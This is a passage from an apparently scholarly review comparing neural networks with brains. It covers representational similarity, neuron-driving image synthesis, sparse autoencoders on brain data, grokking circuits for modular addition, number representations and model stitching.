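| Graph | 0.047 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 |

Transformers did better than the average of word vectors but significantly worse than the hybrid. They represented sentences with swapped roles as about as similar as sentences with a small addition or substitution, while the graph and the hybrid placed the swapped sentences further apart. The results matched the researchers' preregistered predictions, which covered every representation except the graph. In a separate analysis of Llama 3, correlations were slightly positive in two early layers but negative in later layers.

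The brain and these transformers seem to differ in how much a change of roles affects the overall geometry. Language models may still have the information about roles. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the sentences within groups were, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.84, and they also used GPT-4 to label the roles for the hybrid. A reviewer of *When word order matters* argued that a low RSA score may mean only that transformers also represent many other things. A few directions could encode roles clearly while contributing little to the distance between two sentences, and a probe might still find them.

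Within groups of sentences, people's own similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the brain's responses, though one would expect both to reflect what the sentences mean. The graph matched the visual cortex better than the language network, which suggests that the appearance of the text affected the results. After a strict control for responses in the visual cortex, the four representations kept the same ranking, but the transformers' correlations fell sharply. All the correlations within groups are small, and the hybrid's advantage is better evidence that roles affect the brain's response than of how the brain represents them.

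## Findings that have passed between networks and brains

Brain scores compare whole layers with whole brain areas, so a high score doesn't show that any particular finding about a network also holds in a brain. Better evidence comes from cases in which researchers found something in one system and then found or used it in the other. This can be a feature, a method or a prediction. A match is stronger evidence if researchers predicted it before they found it, because anyone who compares thousands of units with thousands of neurons will find some that look alike.

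### Images made to excite chosen neurons

Interpretability researchers often study a unit by starting from random noise and changing the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. Nobody can do this directly with an animal's neuron, because each step requires knowing how every pixel affects the response. But researchers can do it with a network that predicts the neuron's response, and then show the resulting image to the animal.

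In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a network trained to recognize objects to try to control neural activity in visual area V4 of monkeys. They fitted a map from the network's activations to the responses at each recording site, then generated images that this model predicted would drive a chosen site as strongly as possible. The sites typically fired about 40% more for these images than for the most effective of the natural images. The researchers also tried to excite one site while keeping the others quiet, with partial success.

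This is the clearest case of a prediction passing from a network to a brain, because the researchers made it before the experiment and about images unlike those used to fit the map. The map combines many of the network's units to predict each site, so the result doesn't show that V4 neurons have counterparts among those units. Tuckute and colleagues did something similar for language in 2024, using GPT2-XL to find sentences that would strongly drive or suppress the human language network.

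In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) synthesized images to find out what a neuron responds to besides the image that excites it most. They recorded from mouse V1 while the animals viewed 5,100 natural images, and trained a network overnight to predict each neuron's responses. For each neuron, they synthesized the most exciting image, then 20 more that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response at 85% of the maximum or higher.

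The next day, they showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the most exciting image, somewhat less than predicted. Natural images chosen to be even closer to the most exciting image, pixel by pixel, than the varied images were produced only 63% as much response as the varied images. Ordinary photographs would rarely have revealed what these neurons respond to. The network predicted that only 0.006% of 41 million natural image patches would reach the 85% level.

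Here only the method came from work on networks. The predicting network had learned from the mice's own neurons, so its success provides little evidence about whether a network trained to classify photographs resembles mouse V1.

### High-low frequency detectors

The varied images did reveal a feature that researchers had already described in image classifiers. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues (2021) found 15 units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and a coarse, smooth pattern on the other, as when a hummingbird's head is in sharp focus against a blurry background. Each unit responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all 360 degrees. AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 have similar units, all about 30% of the way through the network.

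The layer before the high-low frequency detectors has one group of units that detect fine patterns and another that detect coarse ones, mostly regardless of orientation. Each high-low frequency detector has positive weights from the fine group and negative weights from the coarse group on one side, and the reverse on the other. Later layers use these detectors mainly to find the boundaries of objects.

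Schubert and colleagues had not expected this feature and only speculated that natural vision might have something similar. *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, which first appeared in 2023, found that many V1 neurons divide their part of the visual field in two. Such a neuron responds to a particular pattern in a fixed position in one part, and to almost any piece of a preferred texture in the other. About 77% of the neurons preferred finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part.

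To test this description, Ding and colleagues built new images from a fixed pattern and random pieces of a texture. These images produced 86% of the response that the freely synthesized images did, while images made entirely of texture produced 31%.

Ding and colleagues compare these neurons with high-low frequency detectors when discussing their results, so they didn't test the likeness as a prediction. But their search didn't assume any particular feature, which makes it less likely that they found the resemblance because they wanted to.

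The resemblance is also incomplete. The network's units respond to many kinds of fine patterns next to many kinds of coarse ones, while the mouse neurons are more selective. Their responses fell to 55% when the researchers replaced the fixed pattern with random pieces of natural images, and to 74% when they used another neuron's preferred texture. The researchers also filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with different stripes, then used the predicting network to find the image each neuron was predicted to respond to most strongly. The boundary in that image was defined only by the fineness of the stripes for 39% of neurons, only by their orientation for 22%, and by both for 38%. "Texture boundary" is therefore probably a better label for what the two systems share.

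We also don't know whether mice compute the feature in the same way. Ding and colleagues used a map of connections in one mouse to study 19 neurons and the 570 neurons they connect to. The receiving neurons tended to tolerate more variation in the image than the neurons that sent them signals. This result fits the general idea that later neurons combine simpler inputs, but it doesn't show the arrangement of fine and coarse inputs that Schubert and colleagues found.

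### Concept cells and multimodal neurons

In another case, the brain finding came first. Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported in 2005 that some neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, respond to one person or place presented in very different forms. The team recorded from epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. One neuron fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells.

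*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) described similar units in CLIP's image encoder. One responds to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and pictures of the word "spider". It also responds to actual spiders. Some concept cells also respond to closely related people, such as two actresses from the same television series, so the response to spiders alone doesn't distinguish this unit from concept cells.

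Concept cells can fire when a person remembers something without seeing it, and they can take on a new association after a few exposures. CLIP's units, by contrast, respond only to the current image, and their weights stay fixed after training. Written words also affect recognition differently in CLIP and in people. When Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, whereas a person would read the label and still see an apple.

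CLIP's training on captions also offers a simple explanation for these units, because a photograph of Spider-Man and a picture of his name are both likely to have captions that mention him. The units therefore don't need to share a mechanism with human memory. The match is in what activates them, which is weaker evidence than a match in how they form or what they do.

### The dispute over grid cells

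Grid cells are the hardest of these cases to judge. These neurons, in the entorhinal cortex of rats and other mammals, each fire at many places as the animal moves around a room, and the places form a triangular lattice. Neuroscientists discovered them in 2005 and think they help animals keep track of their position.

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained a recurrent network to work out position from speed and changes of direction. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns. This seemed to show that the need to navigate is enough to produce grid cells, much as training on object recognition had produced good models of monkey inferior temporal cortex.

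But the researchers trained the network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which each fire around one location, and of cells that signal the direction of the head, rather than to output its position as a pair of coordinates. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, varied such choices across many networks of this kind. Most learned to track their position, but few developed grid cells. Lattices depended on details of the simulated place cells, such as a firing area of suitable width and a ring of inhibition around each cell's preferred location. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that real place cells don't have this form.

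A simple calculation shows why the choice matters. Suppose the target activity around each location is a narrow bell curve of width σ minus a wider one of width √2·σ, each with the same total volume. We can describe this shape as a sum of waves. A wave of spatial frequency k has strength

exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−σ²k²)

This is zero at k = 0 and largest at k = √(2 ln 2)/σ, or about 1.18/σ. Three such waves at angles of 60 degrees add up to a triangular lattice with a spacing of about 6.2σ. The favored spacing is therefore 62 centimeters if the researchers choose a width σ of 10 centimeters, and 123 centimeters if they choose 20. A single bell curve has its strongest component at k = 0, so it doesn't favor any lattice spacing. Real grid cells come in several groups with different spacings, which a single width doesn't explain.

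Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators* (2022) that their theory, which uses this kind of wave analysis, predicts which networks should and should not develop grid cells. They argued that the theory therefore predicts the failures Schaeffer and colleagues found, and that dependence on the training target is part of the explanation.

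I think this reply shows that the lattices aren't an accident, but it also supports the main criticism, that navigation alone doesn't produce grid cells in these networks. Researchers who already knew what grid cells look like chose the conditions that do. The critics accept that networks can develop them. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) produced several groups of grid cells with different spacings without using place cells as targets. They built the training objective from existing theories of what grid cells are for, so the result is a useful test of those theories but not evidence that a network will develop grid cells by default.

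### Sparse coding

The most influential thing to pass from the study of brains to interpretability is a method. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties*, wanted to explain why many V1 neurons respond to edges at a particular place and angle. They described small patches of natural images as sums of learned patterns, and looked for patterns that would allow each patch to use only a few. For a patch x, a dictionary D and a list of amounts a, they minimized

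‖x − Da‖² + λ · (penalty on the amounts a)

The learned patterns looked like the short edges that V1 neurons respond to most strongly. Neuroscientists had known about these neurons for decades, so the result explained an old finding rather than predicting a new one.

SAEs have nearly the same objective as sparse coding, but they reconstruct a network's activations instead of image patches. The main practical difference is that sparse coding searches for the best amount of each feature for every patch, while an SAE trains an encoder to compute these amounts in one step. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes the neuroscience work as a study of superposition under another name.

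SAEs inherited assumptions from sparse coding. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that they treat features as independent from one moment to the next, although much of the meaning in language builds up over a passage. Another problem is that sparse coding finds structure in the data it receives. Olshausen and Field got edges from pictures without recording from any neurons. An SAE could similarly find interpretable features that come from the text and not from what the model has learned, which may be why standard interpretability scores don't separate trained transformers from ones with random weights.

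SAEs have since returned to neuroscience. *BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) trained them, one brain region at a time, on fMRI recordings of people looking at natural scenes. An automated system then tested about 1,300 descriptions, such as "open mouths", against the images that most strongly activated each pattern the SAEs found. Using recorded responses alone, an average of 104 descriptions per person matched at least one SAE pattern reasonably well. The figure was 42 for single fMRI voxels (the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures) and 11 for independent component analysis (ICA), an older way of splitting up signals.

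Most of the advantage over ICA disappeared when the researchers added about 120,000 responses predicted by another model. SAEs then matched 219 descriptions, and ICA matched 207. SAEs also tend to produce many more patterns, which gives each description more chances to match one. The method works on brain data, but these results don't show that the brain uses a sparse code of this kind, or that its features match those of a network.

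### Using a network's features to predict the brain

Researchers can compare features directly by training an SAE on a network and using the SAE's features to predict brain activity. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) explains why this could reveal matches that comparing single units can miss. Suppose one system has a unit for a single feature, while every unit in another mixes three independent features equally. The best correlation between such units is 1/√3, or about 0.58, even if both systems encode the same features. In vision models, replacing the units with SAE features raised the match with other models and with human fMRI responses.

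For language, SAE features have so far been easier to interpret than the original activations but no better at predicting brain responses. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) used fMRI recordings of eight people who each heard 200 sentences three times. An average of only 18 Gemma 2 features per voxel predicted the responses about as well as the model's full activations. For voxels that respond most to difficult sentences, adding the features to surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words are, did not improve predictions.

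They used a Matryoshka SAE, which learns its features in nested sets. The first set must approximate the activations on its own, and each later set adds detail. In the language network, the first 128 of about 32,000 features (0.4%) were the most useful for prediction. This fits Mahner and colleagues' finding that vision models with more widely shared dimensions predict monkey IT better. But fMRI is coarse, so it would favor general features even if single neurons were more specific.

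Some of the features are also less interesting than they sound. Two of the most common track how many word fragments a sentence contains. Because all the sentences had the same number of words, these features probably reflect rare words, which language models split into more fragments.

Ten features, including ones for relationships, pronouns and people's actions, predicted the responses of a group of voxels that earlier analyses had left unexplained. Lepori and colleagues then searched for other voxels with the same pattern without using any information about location. In five of the eight people, 80% of the voxels they found lay in a region associated with thinking about other people's minds, compared with 23% of other voxels that the features predicted well. The location is therefore a partly independent check on the labels. However, the pattern did not clearly appear in the other three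 people, and the researchers had no separate test to locate this region in each person.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, used earlier brain studies to predict which of five brain regions would respond to which of five kinds of meaning, such as emotion or location. They marked 10 of the 25 combinations as likely in advance, then used SAE features from GPT2-XL to predict fMRI responses to stories. Seven combinations were statistically significant, and six of these were among the 10, compared with about three expected by chance.

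The predictions were made in advance, so this is stronger evidence than a similarity noticed afterward, though they came from neuroscience and not from the network. The result shows that the features are detailed enough to recover a known map of the brain. Simple ratings of individual words, such as how concrete they are, recovered the map much less well. The study also reports a loss from removing the semantic features, but that loss is larger than all the variance the full model explained, so it is hard to interpret.

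### Removing the features that match the brain

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, ran a larger removal test with a tool called Brain-Scope. They trained SAEs on three models that process video, sound and text, and fitted a linear map from the features to fMRI recordings of four people watching the sitcom *Friends*. For each of seven large brain networks, they picked the 24 features that followed its activity most closely. Removing duplicates left 98 to 115 features per model. They set these features to zero as the model ran and compared the damage with that from removing an equal number of other features.

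| Model | Features removed | Extra loss in correlation with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 98 | 0.010 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 115 | 0.003 |
| Ming-flash-omni-2.0 | 111 | 0.001 |

The losses are small compared with the correlations of roughly 0.35 to 0.38 that predictions from four layers of these models together reach. We would also expect some extra loss, because the researchers chose the features for their match with the brain. The comparison features were a poor match in two of the seven brain networks, which the researchers left out of these figures. Even in the other five, the comparison features carried less activation at the level of single tokens, where the removal takes place, so removing them disturbed the model less. The experiment therefore shows that the selected features matter slightly more than ordinary ones for predicting the brain, but not that they account for most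 of the match.

Removal had a larger effect on what one of the models could do. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on OmniBench, a test with questions about images and sound, fell from 61.3% to 51.7%, while removing the comparison features lowered it by only about half a percentage point. Across five tests, Qwen3-Omni lost 1.7 points more than it did when the comparison features were removed, and more than three quarters of that extra loss came from OmniBench. The other two models showed almost no extra loss. A feature that helps predict the brain may therefore matter much more to one model than to another.

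Zhang and colleagues also tried using brain data to improve the models. They labeled each eight-second stretch of *Friends* with the brain network that responded most, and had another AI model write questions about that stretch. They then added seven small modules to each model, trained each module on the questions for one brain network, and adapted all seven to five public tests. This beat adding untrained modules of the same size in 14 of 15 comparisons, by an average of 3.3 percentage points.

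But the untrained modules had missed the practice on the *Friends* questions, so the gain could have come from that practice rather than from how the brain data divided the questions. The labels were also unreliable. Two pairs of viewers agreed on the most active brain network for only 35% of the stretches, compared with 14% by chance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a fairer comparison would use modules trained on the same questions grouped at random or by topic. If those modules did just as well, the brain data would have contributed little.

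## Why a finding can fail in another network

The importance of a feature, such as a brain-matching feature in Qwen3-Omni, depends on the network's mechanism, meaning the steps that lead from its representation to its output. Two networks can have similar representations and give the same answers but take different steps. Sun and Toneva wrote the procedures for their sorting and counting networks themselves, so those networks were an artificial case. Networks trained on modular addition find their own steps, and the task is small enough to follow from input to output.

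### How a small transformer adds

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock this number is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on the others. It took about 10,000 passes through the data (epochs) to get nearly all of those right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

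The finished network treats numbers as angles:

1. The embedding, a table that gives each number its vector, turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. The attention layer and the units after it compute the cosine and sine of the combined angle. For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
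3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct.
4. The network adds up these scores for five frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from its neighbors. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores cos(2π/113), or 0.998. A second frequency can widen the gap. On a 12-hour clock, the right hour scores 1 at both k = 1 and k = 5, while the next hour scores 0.87 at k = 1 and −0.87 at k = 5. The totals are 2 for the right hour and 0 for the next.

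Terms like those in step 3 explain 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs made the predictions worse, while keeping only those five cut the prediction error by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the hidden layer with formulas made of sines and cosines, and accuracy stayed the same.

This account is unusually complete, but it holds for only part of the training run. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorizes the training pairs and doesn't use the five frequencies. It then builds the addition circuit gradually, while its error on new pairs hardly changes. That error drops suddenly after epoch 9,400, as weight decay removes what the network had memorized. An early and a late checkpoint can therefore both get every training pair right, but by different mechanisms. Researchers can test whether the account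 applies to a given checkpoint by removing the five frequencies from its outputs. If its error on the training pairs doesn't rise, it isn't adding this way.

The account has held up in some different networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same use of sines and cosines in a recurrent network, and confirmed it by intervening on the weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) found similar algorithms in transformers whose weights can take only two or three values, though the same analysis gave noisier results. Changing the task matters more. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), a measure that tracks grokking well in modular addition has to be replaced for multiplication.

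### The same sums by another route

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which lets a network decide from the input how much to take from each position. The other always weighted every position equally. Both placed the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy. The ordinary transformer appeared to add angles as described above, which the researchers call the Clock algorithm. The one with equal weighting used a different method, the Pizza algorithm.

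Step 2 of the Clock multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this multiplication, but fixed attention can't. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only needs to work out which line it is. The midpoint lies at half the combined angle, or directly opposite if the first factor is negative. Taking absolute values removes this ambiguity and doubles the angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The two algorithms then give answer c these scores:

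- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three, it got 91.4%, while the ordinary transformer got 100%. For one isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

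Although both networks have the circles and perfect accuracy, applying Nanda and colleagues' explanation to the second would give the wrong account of how that network combines its inputs and which sums are fragile.

The researchers also trained networks with mixtures of ordinary and fixed attention. More ordinary attention made the Clock more likely, but wider networks needed a larger share of it before they switched, so widening a network can change its algorithm even if the mixture stays the same. Depth also affected the embeddings, which were clearly circular in about 34% of one-layer networks but in only 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Neither formula is meant for embeddings of other shapes. Before reusing either explanation, researchers can check whether the embeddings form circles, and then whether the score for the correct answer depends on a − b.

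### Are the two algorithms really different?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and Pizza networks differ less than this suggests. They grouped the units in the first layer after attention by frequency and plotted the combined input to each group. In both kinds of network, the points formed the same filled disc, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. One of the Clock networks was a model that Zhong and colleagues had released.

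When a network received the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of added together, it formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions. Adding the torus's first coordinate to its third, and its second to its fourth, gives the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all these networks use one family of shapes and that the Clock and the Pizza are no longer a counterexample to universality.

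In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, the same group (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed an algorithm abstract enough to cover both. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each unit in the networks similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the output favors the candidate that fits all the sets. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention all followed this pattern.

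The shared disc is good evidence that the networks hold the two inputs in the same form at that point, but their outputs still respond differently to changes in the input vectors. In Zhong and colleagues' fixed-attention network, small changes to the vectors for a and b had almost the same effect on the outputs, with a similarity of 0.99. In the ordinary transformer, the similarity was 0.33. McCracken and colleagues write that quite different Clock and Pizza circuits can carry out their abstract algorithm. The finding that a network combines several frequencies therefore carries over between the two, but a prediction about the effect of editing one input's vector may not. Researchers can compare these responses directly before relying on such a prediction.

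### The same algorithm in different units

Even networks that add in the same way can spread the work over very different numbers of units. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31 with different learning rules, which determine how each unit's share of the error changes its weights. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same sine-and-cosine computation. To count the units that carried it, the researchers used

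effective number of units = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

where aⱼ is the size of unit j's outgoing weights. The result equals the total number of units if all of them have equally large outgoing weights, and 1 if a single unit has all the weight.

A finding about how concentrated a circuit is may not hold in a layer of a different size. With Adam, a standard optimizer, a layer of 256 units had an effective number of 154, about 60% of the layer, and about 84 units were almost unused. In a layer of 2,048 units, the effective number was 332, or only 16%. When every unit received a learning signal of the same size, the effective numbers rose to 254 and 2,046, though test accuracy with the 256-unit layer fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

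Further training can also move a circuit. Sager and colleagues took networks that had already grokked and trained them for another 30,000 epochs with the other rule. The computation spread out or became more concentrated, depending on the rule, while test accuracy stayed above 95%. A list of important units made before this training would have been out of date afterward, and you could not have told from the accuracy.

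Learning a related task had a similar effect. Networks with concentrated circuits learned subtraction about twice as fast as those with distributed ones, largely by using units that had been almost unused. A researcher who wants to keep using unit labels after fine-tuning should therefore remeasure the units' outgoing weights and the effects of removing those units. These networks are tiny, so the figures are poor evidence about how much fine-tuning rearranges a chatbot.

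### Number representations in language models

Language models also represent numbers partly with waves. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each of which Llama 3 reads as a single token. They applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the embeddings repeat at each period as the numbers increase. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word vectors, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text.

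They then asked whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its vector, such as the remainder modulo 10, which is the last digit. A peak doesn't guarantee that a probe will succeed. Suppose one model places the numbers 0 to 5 on a line at 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, while another places them at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21. In both models, odd numbers lie 1 above even numbers on average, so the peak at period 2 is equally high. But a single cutoff separates odd from even in the first model, while the best cutoff in the second gets only four of the six right.

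The table shows how well probes read the last digit, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. All the models learned from the same ten billion word fragments, except for the changes listed, and all had the peaks.

| Model and training data | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network | 78 |
| Transformer, one number at most per stretch of text | 45 |
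| word2vec, an older method for word vectors | 29 |
| Transformer, numbers swapped between texts | 29 |
| Transformer, every number replaced at random | About 0 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | About 0 |

The models therefore all share the same periods, but only some have geometry that makes the remainders easy to read. The LSTM failed on the remainders even though its peak at period 10 was higher than the transformer's. Adding connections that let information skip layers largely fixed this. A smaller LSTM did no better or worse, so size wasn't the cause. The optimizer also affected the score. Muon, a newer optimizer, did better than AdamW for the transformer (85 against 72) but slightly worse for Mamba-2, another recurrent design.

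Under the right conditions, probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. This is encouraging for researchers who study small models because they are cheaper, but the result covers only one kind of feature and only the embedding of numbers, not the later steps that use them.

Training from scratch on addition gave a different result, which depended on how the model splits up numbers. With sums of up to nine digits, the model handles three digits at a time, so each group of digits in the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from carrying. Both optimizers led to the same peaks and nearly perfect probes. With sums below 1,000, each number is a single fragment, so the model doesn't have to use remainders. The representations then varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights, and one of the two AdamW runs never learned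 to generalize.

Before applying a finding about numbers to another model, researchers can look up how that model splits numbers into tokens and fit a probe to its embeddings. Finding the familiar peaks is not enough to show that the finding applies. Fu and colleagues warn that researchers using any such measurement could mistake a statistical trace of the training text for something the model has learned.

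### One picture, two ways of drawing it

A finding can also fail when the other network gives the right outputs but has no separate part for the concept a researcher wants to change. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the center and outputs the pixel's color. Because the inputs are positions, the researchers could also display each hidden unit's activations as a picture.

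One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures to "breed" and the networks that drew them grew through small random changes. The researchers trained another network with stochastic gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks had different internal representations even though their outputs looked the same. In a similar comparison with a butterfly, the units of the evolved network had simple, symmetrical patterns, while those of the trained one had irregular patterns that lacked the butterfly's symmetry. When the researchers varied the networks' weights, the evolved networks were far better at changing one underlying property of a picture while keeping the rest coherent.

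Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and entangled if pieces that should be independent affect each other. In their example, the units that change hair color in an image generator also change the leaves in the background. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce such representations, including in large models.

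If a network uses different parts for the same computation in different contexts, an interpretability finding could fail even within that network. For example, a direction for arithmetic found in calculus problems might have no effect in physics problems, because a different part does the arithmetic there. Before researchers move a steering direction or edit to another model, they can test it in several unrelated contexts, checking that the intended change occurs in each and that other outputs stay the same.

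But the evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture, and the comparison with language models is an analogy that may not hold. A network that only draws one skull gains little from reusing its parts, whereas a language model needs the same concepts in many tasks. Picbreeder networks also contain units that compute sines and bell curves, which make symmetry and repetition easy to express. And the skull network evolved through a long series of other pictures that people had selected, while the trained network had a single target from the start. Kumar and colleagues accept that this is a toy domain and that other uses of gradient descent may avoid the problem.

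Two of the same researchers, with others, support this last point in a follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026). They trained an autoencoder to compress another network's activations, and penalized that network when its activations were hard to compress. With this penalty, gradient descent produced visibly more regular patterns for the same butterfly, so it doesn't inevitably cause fracture. In a transformer learning division modulo 97, adding the penalty to ordinary weight decay made grokking about 12 times faster. However, faster grokking is only indirect evidence of better-organized concepts, and they have yet to try the method on language models.

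### Matches that mislead

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations, but passing this test doesn't rule out these failures. Smith and colleagues (2025) found that networks can be stitched together even when their representations differ. *Back into Plato's Cave* cites their work as evidence that compatible behavior doesn't imply shared structure.

Stitching can succeed even when two networks represent different things. Suppose that in a set of photographs every clock is red and every dog is blue, and that network A represents only color and network B only shape. A linear map can send A's "red" to B's "clock" and A's "blue" to B's "dog". The stitched network will then classify every photograph in the set correctly, but it will mistake a blue clock for a dog. Stitching is therefore more convincing evidence of shared representations if researchers test it, without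 refitting the map, on inputs that break the usual correlations, such as blue clocks and red dogs.

A map can also hide differences that come from training. Shi and colleagues prove for a simple linear autoencoder that the training procedure determines whether distances match across separate runs. In another idealized model, two contrastive objectives lead to the same order of distances but different geometries. These results suggest comparing two models' objectives and training procedures before expecting a given kind of agreement, though several of the theorems' predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet the theorems' assumptions.

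Model metamers offer another test of whether a network represents images as people do. Researchers make one by adjusting noise until its activations at a chosen layer match those for a real photograph. Feather and colleagues (2023) found that people often can't recognize the result, so by that layer the network has discarded information that people need to recognize the image.

The same method can test whether features that seem to match across two networks really do. If a layer in network A has nearly identical activations for a photograph and its metamer, any feature read from that layer must have nearly the same value for both. If the supposedly matching feature in network B fires for the photograph but not for the metamer, the two features respond to different things.
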